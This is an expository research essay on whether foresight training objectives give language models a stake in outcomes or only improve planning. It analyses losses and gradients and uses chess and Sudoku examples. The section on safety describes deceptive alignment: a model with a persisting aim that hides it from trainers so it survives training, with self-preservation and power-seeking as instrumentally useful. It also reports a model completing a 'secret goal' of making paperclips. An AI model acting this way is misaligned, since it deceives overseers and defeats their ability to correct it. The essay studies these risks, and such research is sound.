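# Whether training language models for foresight changes their incentives or only their planning capability

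## What is the dispute, and which distinctions does it turn on?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers build most of its ability through next-token prediction. They feed the network a huge body of existing writing and adjust it to put high probability on the piece that actually follows, given the text so far. Researchers have since devised foresight objectives, which train the network to predict several later pieces at once, to predict the piece just before a known ending, or to restore pieces hidden anywhere in the text. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models such as DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have adopted the first kind. The dispute is about whether such training changes a model's incentives or only its ability to plan.

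One side holds that training a language model for foresight leaves it indifferent to outcomes. In its strongest form, the argument is that developers fix the training texts in advance, and the loss compares the model's predictions only with those texts. No prediction changes the texts, however far ahead it reaches, so training never favours a prediction because of what it brings about. Training the model to predict ten tokens instead of one only adds more comparisons of the same kind. The model may therefore become much better at working out what comes later without acquiring a stake in outcomes, meaning an incentive or a motive to choose outputs for their effect on what happens afterwards.

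The most developed recent version of this argument concerns a proposed system, the Scientist AI, and not today's language models. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that predicts in order to influence events. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. To build one, they would make training depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior. Under this condition, which they call consequence-invariance, developers also could not choose between saved versions of the model by how each performed after release. They do not offer the same reassurance about ordinary language models, because they think a network trained to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives too. Their system would therefore first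 rewrite its sources so that "X" becomes "author A wrote X".

The other side can accept nearly all of this, because its claim concerns the training that comes after pretraining. Developers usually go on to reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers or completed tasks. A model that can already identify which first step leads to a given ending lacks only an incentive to choose the step for the sake of that ending, and reward can provide one. On this view, the worry remains even if the pretraining loss is harmless, because the model keeps its planning capability after pretraining ends.

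*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to run several steps ahead in their internal states before committing to a token. The loss checks each of those steps against the true tokens that follow, so every target is fixed text. The resulting models substantially outperformed the baselines on mazes and Sudoku. Both sides could cite this experiment, since it improved planning while keeping the targets fixed. Their disagreement must therefore be about whether we can infer much about the model that developers eventually release from the absence of a reward for consequences during pretraining.

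### How a language model learns from text

Take the sentence "The keeper fed an orangutan." Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For simplicity, let each word here be one token. Given "The keeper fed", the model must spread probability over every token in its vocabulary, and the loss looks up how much it put on the true one, "an". The next-token loss, as Huang and colleagues define it, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

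$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln P_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $w_i$ is the actual token at position $i$, $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network. If the model gives "an" a probability of 0.1, that position adds about 2.30 to the sum, while a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps that lower the average.

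Suppose the model had put most of its probability on "a". During training, it still receives the true text, "The keeper fed an", at the next position and must predict "orangutan" from there. This is called teacher forcing, and it means the model always gets the true earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. Multi-token prediction also uses teacher forcing. In the version that Huang and colleagues study, the model predicts "an" and "orangutan" in parallel from "The keeper fed". DeepSeek-V3 uses a sequential version, in which the part of the network that predicts "orangutan" also receives the true "an".

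Unlike next-token training, generating text feeds the model's outputs back to it as inputs. The software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so if the model writes "a", it has to continue from "a".

Pretraining is the first phase, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained is a base model. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model writes an answer or attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. These data are on-policy, meaning that the current model generated them, whereas pretraining is offline and uses data fixed beforehand. *AI Safety* (2026), which argues for the Scientist AI design, contrasts that design with current frontier models, whose training rewards outputs according to their downstream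 effects.

### Three things called myopia

Safety researchers often discuss all this under the heading of myopia, and the word has caused a good deal of trouble. Since 2023 some of them have separated three meanings:

1. *Cognitive myopia*: the model does not think about the future.
2. *Prediction myopia*: the model cares only about the accuracy of its next prediction.
3. *Consequence-blindness*: the model ignores the effects of its own outputs.

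Even plain next-token prediction works against cognitive myopia, because thinking about the future can improve the present prediction. For example, whether "a" or "an" follows "The keeper fed" depends on the animal, which comes one token later. A network that estimates which animal is likely will predict the article better than one that uses only how common the two articles are.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes teacher-forced models as myopic because they tend to exploit local shortcuts on a path-finding task instead of learning to look ahead. Machine-learning researchers treat this cognitive myopia as a defect that foresight objectives are supposed to fix, but safety researchers have often used "myopic" to describe a safeguard. Someone who reads both literatures can easily mistake a report of better lookahead for a report that a safeguard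 is gone, when the experiment measured only whether the model solved the task.

Prediction myopia fails because of the architecture of transformers, the standard design for language models. Later positions can read the results of computations at earlier positions, so when a later prediction is wrong, training also adjusts the earlier computations through these connections. Training can therefore favour pre-caching, which means computing something at one position because later positions will need it. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", a network may immediately retrieve the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is". If capacity is tight, this preparation can reduce accuracy on the current token. With unlimited capacity there would be no conflict, because the best prediction of the next token is its true conditional probability whether or not training also scores later tokens.

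Consequence-blindness concerns the effect of a prediction after it leaves the network, and the term describes training better than it describes models. Training is consequence-blind if it never rewards an output for its effect on later data or events. Next-token prediction on fixed text meets that definition even when the network pre-caches, because pre-caching passes only internal computation to later positions, and the true text still replaces the network's guess. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers a different case, an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. Such a system might improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. Training on fixed text does not reward this, because the text used to score the predictions already exists.

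### A chess game in the training data

Chess transcripts make the difference easier to see. Suppose the training set includes a game between two beginners, with their low ratings in the header:

> 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nf6 4. Qxf7#

After White's third move, the queen threatens to take the pawn on f7 with checkmate, and the model must predict Black's reply. A strong player would see the threat and stop it, for instance by moving a pawn to g6. A beginner may well bring out the knight, as Black does here, and be checkmated on the next move. To assign good probabilities, the model has to work out what White threatens and then judge whether this particular player has noticed. A predictor that does this isn't cognitively myopic.

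Training also doesn't reward the network for trying to save Black. The transcript already contains the blunder and the mate, so the game ends on move four whatever probability the network gave to the pawn move. A network that favoured good defence in beginners' games would predict those games less accurately. Favouring the blunder because a forced mate makes the next token easy to predict wouldn't help either, since the prediction doesn't affect which position comes next. A network can therefore be trained without regard to the consequences of its predictions and still reason extensively about the consequences of moves.

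In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model on real chess games with next-character prediction as its only task and no prior knowledge of the rules. Using linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity, he found a representation of the board that he could edit by intervening on that activity. The model had also learned to estimate player skill, which helps it predict the next character. When he added a "player skill" direction to its internal activity, its win rate rose by up to 2.6 times. This suggests that the unmodified model usually played below its ability because it was trained to predict likely moves rather than winning ones.

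None of this shows that a network searches through future moves. It could use a representation of the board and an estimate of skill for lookahead, but it might instead apply fairly shallow rules to them. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) goes further, interpreting the literature as suggesting that strong chess models also represent tactical consequences. However, the language-model result it cites covers piece locations and player strength, while its evidence on wider chess concepts comes from AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself.

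Indifference to winning can be a design goal. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a chess model called Allie that receives both players' ratings at the start of each game, on a scale set by a weak token for 500 and a strong token for 3000. Another token records whether the game ended by resignation or checkmate. Allie's builders want a weak opponent when they ask for one, so a predictor that always tried to win would not meet their goal.

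### Three things called an incentive

In the chess game, the loss rewards accurate probabilities, while Black wants to avoid being mated. People use "incentive" for both, and also for any preference the trained network may have. This report uses a separate term for each. A *training incentive* is a kind of behaviour that training reinforces because it lowers the loss or raises the reward. A *learned motive* is a preference the trained model actually has. A *depicted motive* belongs to a character in the text.

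Base models often write about characters with motives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job that he secretly wants. The base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent David's ambition in some way, but it didn't need to have that ambition itself.

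The same authors started a reply for Claude Opus 4, a model that had already been through later training, with a line of private thinking about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model completed it with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that the later training had encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in stories of AI takeover, and the model probably supplied a secret that an AI character might have. The sinister motive in the text is therefore poor evidence that the network has a motive of its own. But a depicted plan can still have real effects if software lets the character send e-mails or run programs.

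It is harder to judge how a training incentive shapes the motives a network learns. Suppose a network had some long-range aim and predicted text well only because good predictions served that aim. Its loss on the training data could be as low as that of a network with no aims, so we could not tell them apart by loss alone. A network may therefore have a motive to steer outcomes even if training gave it no incentive to do so.

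Bengio and colleagues accept that this gap needs an argument of its own. They bound the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor, one whose use would carry too high a risk of serious harm even behind a safety filter:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training has favoured some over others, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training can raise that share. They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ to stay small because no training signal points towards such errors. The inequality is reassuring only if both expectations hold, and the paper supports them with plausibility arguments, not measurements on a trained system. Consequence-blind training removes one cause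 of a learned motive, but how many others remain is an open question. Marks and colleagues leave a similar question open about whether all of today's assistants' goal-directed behaviour comes from the character they play, or some of it comes from the underlying network.

### Why a stake in outcomes matters for safety

A model with an aim that extends beyond the current conversation may recognize that its trainers will alter it if its answers reveal that aim. It then has a reason to give the answers they want, keep the aim through training, and act on it later. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment. Planning capability is necessary for it but far from sufficient, because the model must also choose its outputs for their consequences. A model without that disposition has no such reason to mislead anyone, however well it plans. Bengio and colleagues add the familiar point that self-preservation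 and seeking power are useful for almost any goal, so the aim need not be malicious.

Some alignment researchers doubt that myopia is the right thing to worry about. A model that plans across a conversation to earn a high rating does care about consequences, but only those that end with the conversation. Deceptive alignment requires a goal that persists after the rating and the training update that follows. These researchers see no obvious way for rewarding whole answers to produce such a goal. They add that a pure predictor with a long-range goal would behave well in training for the same reason as a rewarded model with one. If they are right, the worried side still has to explain how rewarding task completion produces a motive to deceive developers, and the reassured side can't rule out that motive by pointing out that the training data is fixed.

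## What do multi-token, belief-state and diffusion losses train a model to do?

The reassured side's argument holds only if the correct answers in training come from a fixed text, as they plainly do in next-token prediction. Every foresight objective changes the input, the prediction, the source of the answers, or the part of the network that developers keep for use. Two recent designs bring the model's own internal states into training, and whether the argument still covers them depends on where in training those states are used.

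A transformer represents each position in a text as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises that vector layer by layer. The last layer's output is the position's *hidden state*. An output head then converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the designs below differ in how they use hidden states.

### Parallel heads on a shared trunk

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave multi-token prediction the form from which later work usually starts. A shared trunk, containing most of the layers, processes the text so far. Then $k$ separate heads take the trunk's output at the current position and predict the next $k$ tokens, one head for each distance. If we average over heads, as Huang and colleagues do, the loss is

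$$L_k(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\ln P_{\theta,m}(w_{t+m}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

where $P_{\theta,m}$ is the probability from the head that predicts $m$ tokens ahead. With $k=1$ this is ordinary next-token prediction.

With $k=2$, the model is trained to predict "orangutan" twice. The second head predicts it from "The keeper fed", and the first head predicts it one step later from "The keeper fed an", since teacher forcing supplies the true article.

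Gloeckle and colleagues make each head a single transformer layer, and all the heads share the final step that converts their output into vocabulary probabilities. For every extra head, they removed a layer from the trunk, so the models they compared had equal numbers of parameters. A single layer can't do much planning on its own, so the trunk has to supply most of what the later heads need. Training therefore rewards the trunk directly for computing things that bear on later tokens, whereas next-token prediction rewards pre-caching only through the losses at later positions.

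The simplest way to generate text is to use the first head and discard the others. The model then writes one token at a time, as a next-token model does. Any difference in behaviour between the two comes from how training with the extra heads changed the trunk.

Gloeckle and colleagues offer an explanation, which they label speculation, of why this should help. Let $X$ be the next token and $Y$ the one after it. The uncertainty about a token, $H$, splits into a part that the other token would remove and a part that it would not:

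$$H(X) = I(X;Y) + H(X\mid Y)$$

$$H(X)+H(Y) = 2\,I(X;Y) + H(X\mid Y) + H(Y\mid X)$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much either token reveals about the other. The first line describes next-token prediction and the second describes two-token prediction. The paper sets aside $H(Y\mid X)$ because it appears again at the next position. Two-token prediction then gives twice as much weight to $I(X;Y)$, the part of the next token that matters for what follows.

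"Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction" considers a text in which one transition is hard to predict and determines how the text continues, while the others are easy. With $k$ heads, the hard transition affects $k(k+1)/2$ terms in the loss, and an ordinary transition gets a weight of $k$. With four heads, those weights are 10 and 4. A mistake at the hard transition therefore adds more to the loss than it would under next-token prediction. But the correct choice there is still the one the writer made, whether or not it led to a good outcome.

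### What separate heads cannot express

Suppose half of all texts continue "The keeper fed" with "an orangutan" and the other half with "a lion". The best possible first head gives "an" and "a" a probability of one half each, and the best possible second head does the same for "orangutan" and "lion". These probabilities are correct, but they don't show which article belongs with which animal. If we drew one token from each head independently, we would get "an lion" or "a orangutan" half the time.

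Each head learns the marginal distribution of its own token, not the joint distribution of the tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues start their derivation from the joint probability of the next $k$ tokens but, for tractability, assume that the heads predict independently given the trunk's output. More training doesn't remove this limitation. In the example, the two heads' losses add up to at least $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$, while a model of the pair could reach $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The difference is the mutual information between the two tokens.

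Ordinary generation avoids the problem because it uses only the first head. Once that head has produced "an", the whole network runs again on the longer text, and the first head can now put all its probability on "orangutan". The limitation still affects what the trunk learns, because a trunk can minimize every head's loss without recording how the later tokens depend on each other.

### DeepSeek's sequential version

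The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a variant that keeps this dependence. Behind the main network sits a small module with one transformer block. To predict the token two places ahead, it combines the hidden state $h_t$ with the embedding of the true next token, which is the vector that represents that token at the network's input:

$$h^{(1)}_t = \text{Block}\big(M\,[\,h_t\,;\,\text{Emb}(w_{t+1})\,]\big)$$

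The matrix $M$ merges the two vectors into one of the usual size. The formula omits an earlier step that normalises them. The output head, which the module shares with the main network, then turns $h^{(1)}_t$ into probabilities for $w_{t+2}$. A second module could take $h^{(1)}_t$ and the true $w_{t+2}$ and predict $w_{t+3}$, and so on. Developers average the modules' losses, multiply the average by a chosen weight and add the result to the next-token loss.

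In the keeper example, the module receives "an" and can put all its probability on "orangutan". Multiplying the main network's probability for "an" by the module's probability for "orangutan" gives the joint probability of "an orangutan".

The main network predicts the same token from the same true text one position later, but it can use its full depth after "an" arrives, while the module has only one block. Training can therefore lower the module's loss by having $h_t$ already contain the results of work that the following prediction needs. The technical report says only that the objective may lead the model to plan its representations ahead.

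DeepSeek can discard the modules after training, because the main network works without them. It can also keep them for *speculative decoding*, a way of generating text faster. The module drafts an extra token using little compute, and the software keeps the draft if the main network accepts it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that in practice 80 to 90% of the drafts for the second token pass, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. Most second tokens therefore seem fairly easy to predict once the first is known, so much of the extra training signal probably has little to do with planning.

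According to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), the developers of MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next have adopted the same architecture. Speed alone would be reason enough to adopt it, so a multi-token module in a released model is weak evidence that its developers wanted more planning, and even weaker evidence that the model plans more.

### Predicting inward from both ends

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) changes the input as well as the prediction. Its model has two transformer encoders. A forward encoder $F$ turns the beginning of a text into a vector, and a backward encoder $B$ does the same for the end, working from the last token towards the middle. A gap of one or more missing tokens separates the beginning from the end. Two output heads receive both vectors, and one predicts the first token of the gap while the other predicts the last.

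Let the beginning be "The keeper" and the end "orangutan". The model must predict "fed", which follows the beginning, and "an", which comes just before the end. In general, if the known beginning stops at position $t$ and the known end starts at position $s$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\ln P_{\text{next}}\big(w_{t+1}\mid F(w_{1:t}),B(w_{s:n})\big)\;-\;\ln P_{\text{prev}}\big(w_{s-1}\mid F(w_{1:t}),B(w_{s:n})\big)$$

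where $w_{1:t}$ stands for $w_1,\dots,w_t$. Training averages this over beginnings and ends, including an empty end. Everything in the formula comes from the text, and that includes the ending, which a next-token model never receives in advance.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so the method takes a lot of compute. On a dataset of short children's stories, the original version completed about 0.2 training steps per second, compared with 3.1 for a standard model. Hu and colleagues later raised this to 0.8 by using 2% of the pairs and giving both encoders the same weights.

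When generating text, the model receives an empty ending. The vector for an empty ending never changes, so it can be computed once and stored. The backward encoder is then unnecessary, and the remaining model is about the size of an ordinary language model and writes from left to right.

A user can also supply a real ending and have the model fill in the middle. Hu and colleagues tried this on the children's stories, fixing the opening and closing passages. The next-token head then gives high probability to words that usually occur between such passages. In a sense the model is pursuing a goal, but the user supplies that goal and can change it from one story to the next.

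### When a hidden state contains everything useful about the future

The model is named after the *belief state*. Hu and colleagues define a vector as a belief state for a prefix if some randomized procedure can use the vector alone to sample continuations with their true probabilities. The vector therefore contains all the information in the prefix that helps predict what follows.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal model, one whose two heads give the true conditional probabilities for every beginning and every end. In such a model, the forward encoder's output $F(w_{1:t})$ is a belief state. The proof is short. By the chain rule of probability, we can write the probability of a continuation from the back:

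$$P(w_{t+1:n}\mid w_{1:t}) = P(w_n\mid w_{1:t})\;P(w_{n-1}\mid w_{1:t},w_n)\cdots P(w_{t+1}\mid w_{1:t},w_{t+2:n})$$

The ideal previous-token head outputs every factor, since each is the probability of a token given the prefix and everything after that token. We can therefore sample the last token from $F(w_{1:t})$ and an empty suffix, run the backward encoder on that token, sample the one before it, and continue until we reach the prefix. This procedure uses the prefix only through $F(w_{1:t})$, so that vector is enough to sample the whole continuation.

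Next-token prediction offers no such guarantee. Hu and colleagues prove this with a language of only two sequences, ACA and BCB, each equally likely. The second letter is always C, so a perfect next-token predictor can give A and B the same hidden state. It can still predict the third letter by attending to the first. Its loss is as low as possible, even though the hidden state after the first letter contains no information about how the sequence ends.

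Parallel heads would fix that case, because the second head's prediction depends on the first letter. Hu and colleagues give a counterexample for parallel heads with four equally likely sequences: DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The two letters after D match, and the two after S differ. Taken alone, each later letter is equally likely to be A or B after either D or S, so every head should make the same predictions in both cases. A perfect model can again merge the two states and lose the information about whether the later letters match.

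Supplying the true intermediate token, as DeepSeek does, might help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* contains a proof for a related design, in which a module combines one hidden state with the true intermediate tokens and so learns the joint distribution of the next $k$ tokens. The hidden state is a belief state if that joint distribution determines the distribution of all later tokens. Two tokens are enough in the D and S language, but ten may not be enough in a novel, where two openings can differ only in a detail that becomes important three hundred pages later.

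The two negative results show that a perfect predictor *can* lack belief states, but they don't show that trained networks usually lack them, because Hu and colleagues built the predictors by hand. The results also concern only one vector per position. Attention gives a transformer access to its vectors for all earlier positions, so the first letter is still available to a model whose current hidden state omits it. Hu and colleagues cite work that finds belief states spread across a standard transformer's internal activity.

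The positive theorem concerns the information in a representation and establishes little about computation. An exact copy of the prefix counts as a belief state, because the true distribution of the continuation depends only on the prefix. Similarly, a copy of a chess position contains the information needed to find a mate, but the mate still has to be worked out. Hu and colleagues argue that no more complex objective could elicit more information than theirs, which seems right for information about the future of the text. How well a trained network uses that information has to be tested experimentally. Even a complete belief state is a forecast, so in the beginners' chess game it would include the high chance that Black overlooks the threat but wouldn't mark that outcome as bad.

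### Predicting the next hidden state

Next-latent prediction aims at the same guarantee without a second transformer. Training adds a small network, the dynamics model, which receives the hidden state $h_t$ and the true next token $w_{t+1}$ and predicts the hidden state that the transformer will have after processing that token. Call the prediction $\hat h_{t+1}$. For a single step ahead, the loss at each position is

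$$-\ln P_\theta(w_{t+1}\mid h_t)\;+\;\lambda_h\,\text{dist}\big(\hat h_{t+1},\,\overline{h}_{t+1}\big)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid \overline{h}_{t+1})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid\hat h_{t+1})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The second measures the distance between the predicted and actual hidden states. The third compares the token probabilities that the output head computes from these two states, so it penalizes errors in the predicted state that change those probabilities. The constants $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ weight the second and third terms. The bar over $h_{t+1}$ marks a *stop-gradient*, so training treats this state as a constant when it calculates the update.

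The ACA and BCB language shows why this should produce belief states. The hidden state after AC must differ from the one after BC, because the next letter differs. The dynamics model has to predict each of these states from the state after the first letter and the letter C. Since C is the same in both cases, the state after the first letter must already record whether that letter was A or B.

The general proof in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* extends this reasoning to every position. If the next-token and state predictions are perfect, we can sample a token from $h_t$, use the dynamics model to produce $h_{t+1}$, sample again and continue to the end. Predicting one state ahead is enough for the theorem, but the experiments often trained the dynamics model to predict several states in a row, each from the model's previous prediction and the true tokens, because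 that gives a richer training signal.

The argument fails if the dynamics model can attend to all earlier states, because it could then retrieve the A directly and $h_t$ would not need to keep it. DeepSeek's module has full attention over the text, so it puts no comparable pressure on a single hidden state to store earlier information. For this reason, the same paper's later suggestions for a stronger dynamics model restrict its attention to a short window.

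For a model with about 1.3 billion parameters, one-step next-latent training ran as fast as next-token training, at 3.09 steps per second, while the Belief State Transformer ran at 0.89. After training, developers can drop the dynamics model or use it to draft tokens. Its drafts can be longer than the number of steps it learned to predict.

For the dispute, this loss differs from the others in where its target comes from. The text determines $w_{t+1}$, but the transformer itself computes $h_{t+1}$, so the target shifts whenever training changes the transformer. In principle, the transformer could do well on this loss by making all hidden states identical, since the next one would then be trivial to predict. The next-token term discourages this, because identical states would predict tokens badly. The stop-gradient also keeps an update from pulling the target directly towards the prediction,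 but the same weights produce both, so the target still moves from one update to the next. The experimenters sometimes saw the state-prediction error rise during pretraining, which they list as an open question. The moving target might be part of the explanation.

Even so, the transformer computes $h_{t+1}$ from the true text up to that point, not from tokens the model has sampled.

### Feeding hidden states back in

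The latent lookahead of Noci and colleagues keeps the text as the only source of answers and changes the input. At a chosen position $i$, the software takes the hidden state and appends it to the network's input as if it were another token. It runs the network again, appends the new hidden state, and repeats this until there are $\tau$ of them, $z_{i,1},\dots,z_{i,\tau}$. After one more run, the loss compares each appended position with a true token:

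$$L = L_{\text{next-token}} - \sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau}\ln P_\theta\big(w_{i+j}\mid w_{1:i},\,z_{i,1},\dots,z_{i,\tau}\big)$$

$S$ is the set of chosen positions, and the network predicts $w_{i+j}$ from the $j$-th appended state. The appended states can all attend to one another in both directions, so what the network computes about the fourth step can change its prediction for the first.

Noci and colleagues illustrate this with a four-by-four Sudoku. The row and column of the first empty cell allow either 1 or 3. Two cells further on, only 3 is possible. Once the network has established that, it can go back and rule out 3 for the first cell. A model that fills in the first cell immediately has to rule out 3 within one pass.

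The appended states don't come with the true tokens in between, so when the network predicts the third cell, it builds on its own vectors for the first two. Teacher forcing therefore doesn't apply within the lookahead. An early mistake can mislead later steps, but training adjusts the whole chain because the vectors are continuous and gradients can pass back through all $\tau$ runs. If the model sampled digits along the way, training could do this less directly, and the model would have to choose one digit at each step, whereas a vector can represent several candidates at once.

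This is also the design that keeps most of its added machinery after training. The extra heads and modules of multi-token prediction can be removed once training ends, but a lookahead model still runs its $\tau$ steps before it writes the next token. In the main experiments, Noci and colleagues placed a single lookahead directly after the question and made it as long as the answer, which meant 70 steps for a full-sized Sudoku. They also devised an attention pattern that lets lookaheads at different positions run in parallel during training, so the number of runs stays proportional to $\tau$ however many positions they choose.

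### Restoring hidden tokens in any order

Masked diffusion gives up the left-to-right order. For each training text, the software draws a masking rate $r$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a blank with probability $r$. At a rate of 0.2 most of the text is visible, and at 0.9 very little of it is. The network receives what is left, with attention running in both directions, and predicts all the missing tokens. In its simplest form the loss is

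$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} -\ln P_\theta(w_i\mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over texts, masking rates and choices of blanks. The weight $1/r$ compensates for the fact that a lightly masked text has few blanks to score. It also has a neat consequence, which we can check on the two tokens "an orangutan":

- Only "an" is missing with probability $r(1-r)$. After multiplying by $1/r$ and averaging over all rates, this case counts one half.
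- Only "orangutan" is missing equally often, and it also counts one half.
- Both are missing with probability $r^2$, which comes to one half as well.

Written out, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[-\ln P(\text{an})-\ln P(\text{orangutan}\mid\text{an})\big]+\tfrac12\big[-\ln P(\text{orangutan})-\ln P(\text{an}\mid\text{orangutan})\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss for predicting the pair from left to right, and the second is the loss for predicting it from right to left. For a text of any length, masked diffusion is next-token prediction averaged over every order in which the tokens could be uncovered. In many of those orders the end of the text comes before its middle, so the model is often trained to infer what led to a given ending. The Belief State Transformer's training tasks are a special case in which the text has one continuous gap and the loss counts only the tokens at the gap's edges.

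To write a text, the software starts with the prompt followed by a row of blanks. It runs the network, fills some of the blanks with tokens drawn from its predictions, and repeats this on the partly filled text until no blanks remain. In the basic scheme, going from rate $r$ to a lower rate $r'$ fills each blank with probability $(r-r')/r$, and tokens do not change once written. Many implementations instead fill the blanks where the network is most confident. Noci and colleagues point out that such models can vary how much computation they use on a text, since the software can fill the blanks in few rounds or many.

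Generating text in fewer rounds is faster but brings back the problem with parallel heads. If the software fills in the article and the animal in the same round, it draws each from a separate distribution and may again write "an lion". Filling them in one after the other lets the second draw take account of the first.

During training, every visible token comes from the training text. The model conditions on its own earlier outputs only when it generates text after training, as an ordinary language model does.

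### Where the model's own output enters training

None of these losses trains the model on text it has written, so "own output" in the table means hidden states that return to the transformer as input or serve as training targets. The term excludes states that one part of a network passes to the next, as DeepSeek's main network does to its module, because the layers of any network do that.

| Loss | Source of the correct answer | Own output enters during training | Kept for generation |
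| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | The text | Neither input nor target | The whole network |
| Multi-token prediction, parallel heads | The text | Neither input nor target | Trunk and first head; the other heads only for drafting |
| Multi-token prediction, sequential modules | The text | Neither input nor target | Main network; the modules only for drafting |
| Belief State Transformer | The text | Neither input nor target | Forward encoder, output head and a stored vector for the empty ending |
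| Next-latent prediction | The text for tokens, the transformer for hidden states | Target; with several steps, also the input of the dynamics model | The transformer; the dynamics model only for drafting |
| Latent lookahead | The text | Input | The whole network, including the lookahead steps |
| Masked diffusion | The text | Neither input nor target | The whole network, run once per round |

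## Does a loss on later tokens give a model a stake in which tokens come?

Training favours steering only if some part of an update rewards an output for what it brings about. We can look for such a part in the gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect the loss.

Let $D$ be the distribution from which the training texts come, and let $\ell(\theta;w)$ be the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on the text $w$. This loss may cover one token per position, the next ten, or any set of blanks. Training lowers its average over the texts, and the gradient of that average is

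$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim D}[\ell(\theta;w)] = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim D}[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;w)]$$

Now suppose the texts depended on the network's outputs, so that a distribution $D_\theta$ replaced $D$. The gradient would gain a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim D_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;w)] + \mathbb{E}_{w\sim D_\theta}[\ell(\theta;w)\,\nabla_\theta \ln D_\theta(w)]$$

Updates that follow the first term improve the model's predictions on existing texts. Updates that follow the second make low-loss texts more common, for example by leading the model to write text that is easy to continue. Pretraining on a fixed corpus has no second term, because $D$ does not depend on $\theta$. Scoring ten later tokens instead of one changes only $\ell$, so there is still no second term.

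The inputs don't depend on the network's outputs either. Teacher forcing takes them from the corpus, as *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) explains. Masked diffusion also averages the loss over random blanks, as the formula in *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) shows, but the network doesn't influence which blanks the software picks.

In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the alignment researcher janus (2023) makes the same argument without calculus and adds that people often confuse getting better at prediction with making the text easier to predict. The post also acknowledges that text written by language models complicates the premise that the data is fixed.

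The missing term also explains why a base model can get stuck repeating a phrase when it generates text. During pretraining, the true text always replaces the model's prediction, so the loss can't directly discourage a prediction that would lead into a loop. If the loss did reward steering, we would expect it to reward steering away from these loops.

Much of the rest of the argument comes from Caspar Oesterheld's comments on janus's post. He cautions that a network could still learn a motive that no update rewarded.

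### A worked example in bits

Suppose two tokens follow a certain prefix. The first is A in 60% of the texts and B in the other 40%. The second is equally likely to be any of four tokens after A, but is always the same token after B. If there were a pressure towards predictable futures, it would favour B, even though B is less common, because B leaves no uncertainty about the second token.

We can measure the loss in bits by taking logarithms to base 2, so that predicting a fair coin costs one bit. An honest network gives A 60% and B 40%. Its expected loss on the first token is

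$$0.6\log_2\frac{1}{0.6}+0.4\log_2\frac{1}{0.4}\approx 0.97$$

The second token costs two bits after A and nothing after B, which averages 1.2. The pair therefore costs about 2.17 bits.

A second network favours B and gives it 90%. Its first token now costs

$$0.6\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}+0.4\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}\approx 2.05$$

and the second still costs 1.2, because the real text continues with A 60% of the time and teacher forcing puts that A into the input. The total comes to 3.25 bits. Favouring B has cost the network more than a bit and made nothing easier to predict.

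Parallel heads don't change this. A head that must predict the second token from the prefix alone minimizes its loss by giving 15% probability to each of A's four successors and 40% to B's. Its expected loss is then 2.17 bits whatever the first head predicts, so if the first head gives B more than 40%, it raises only its own loss.

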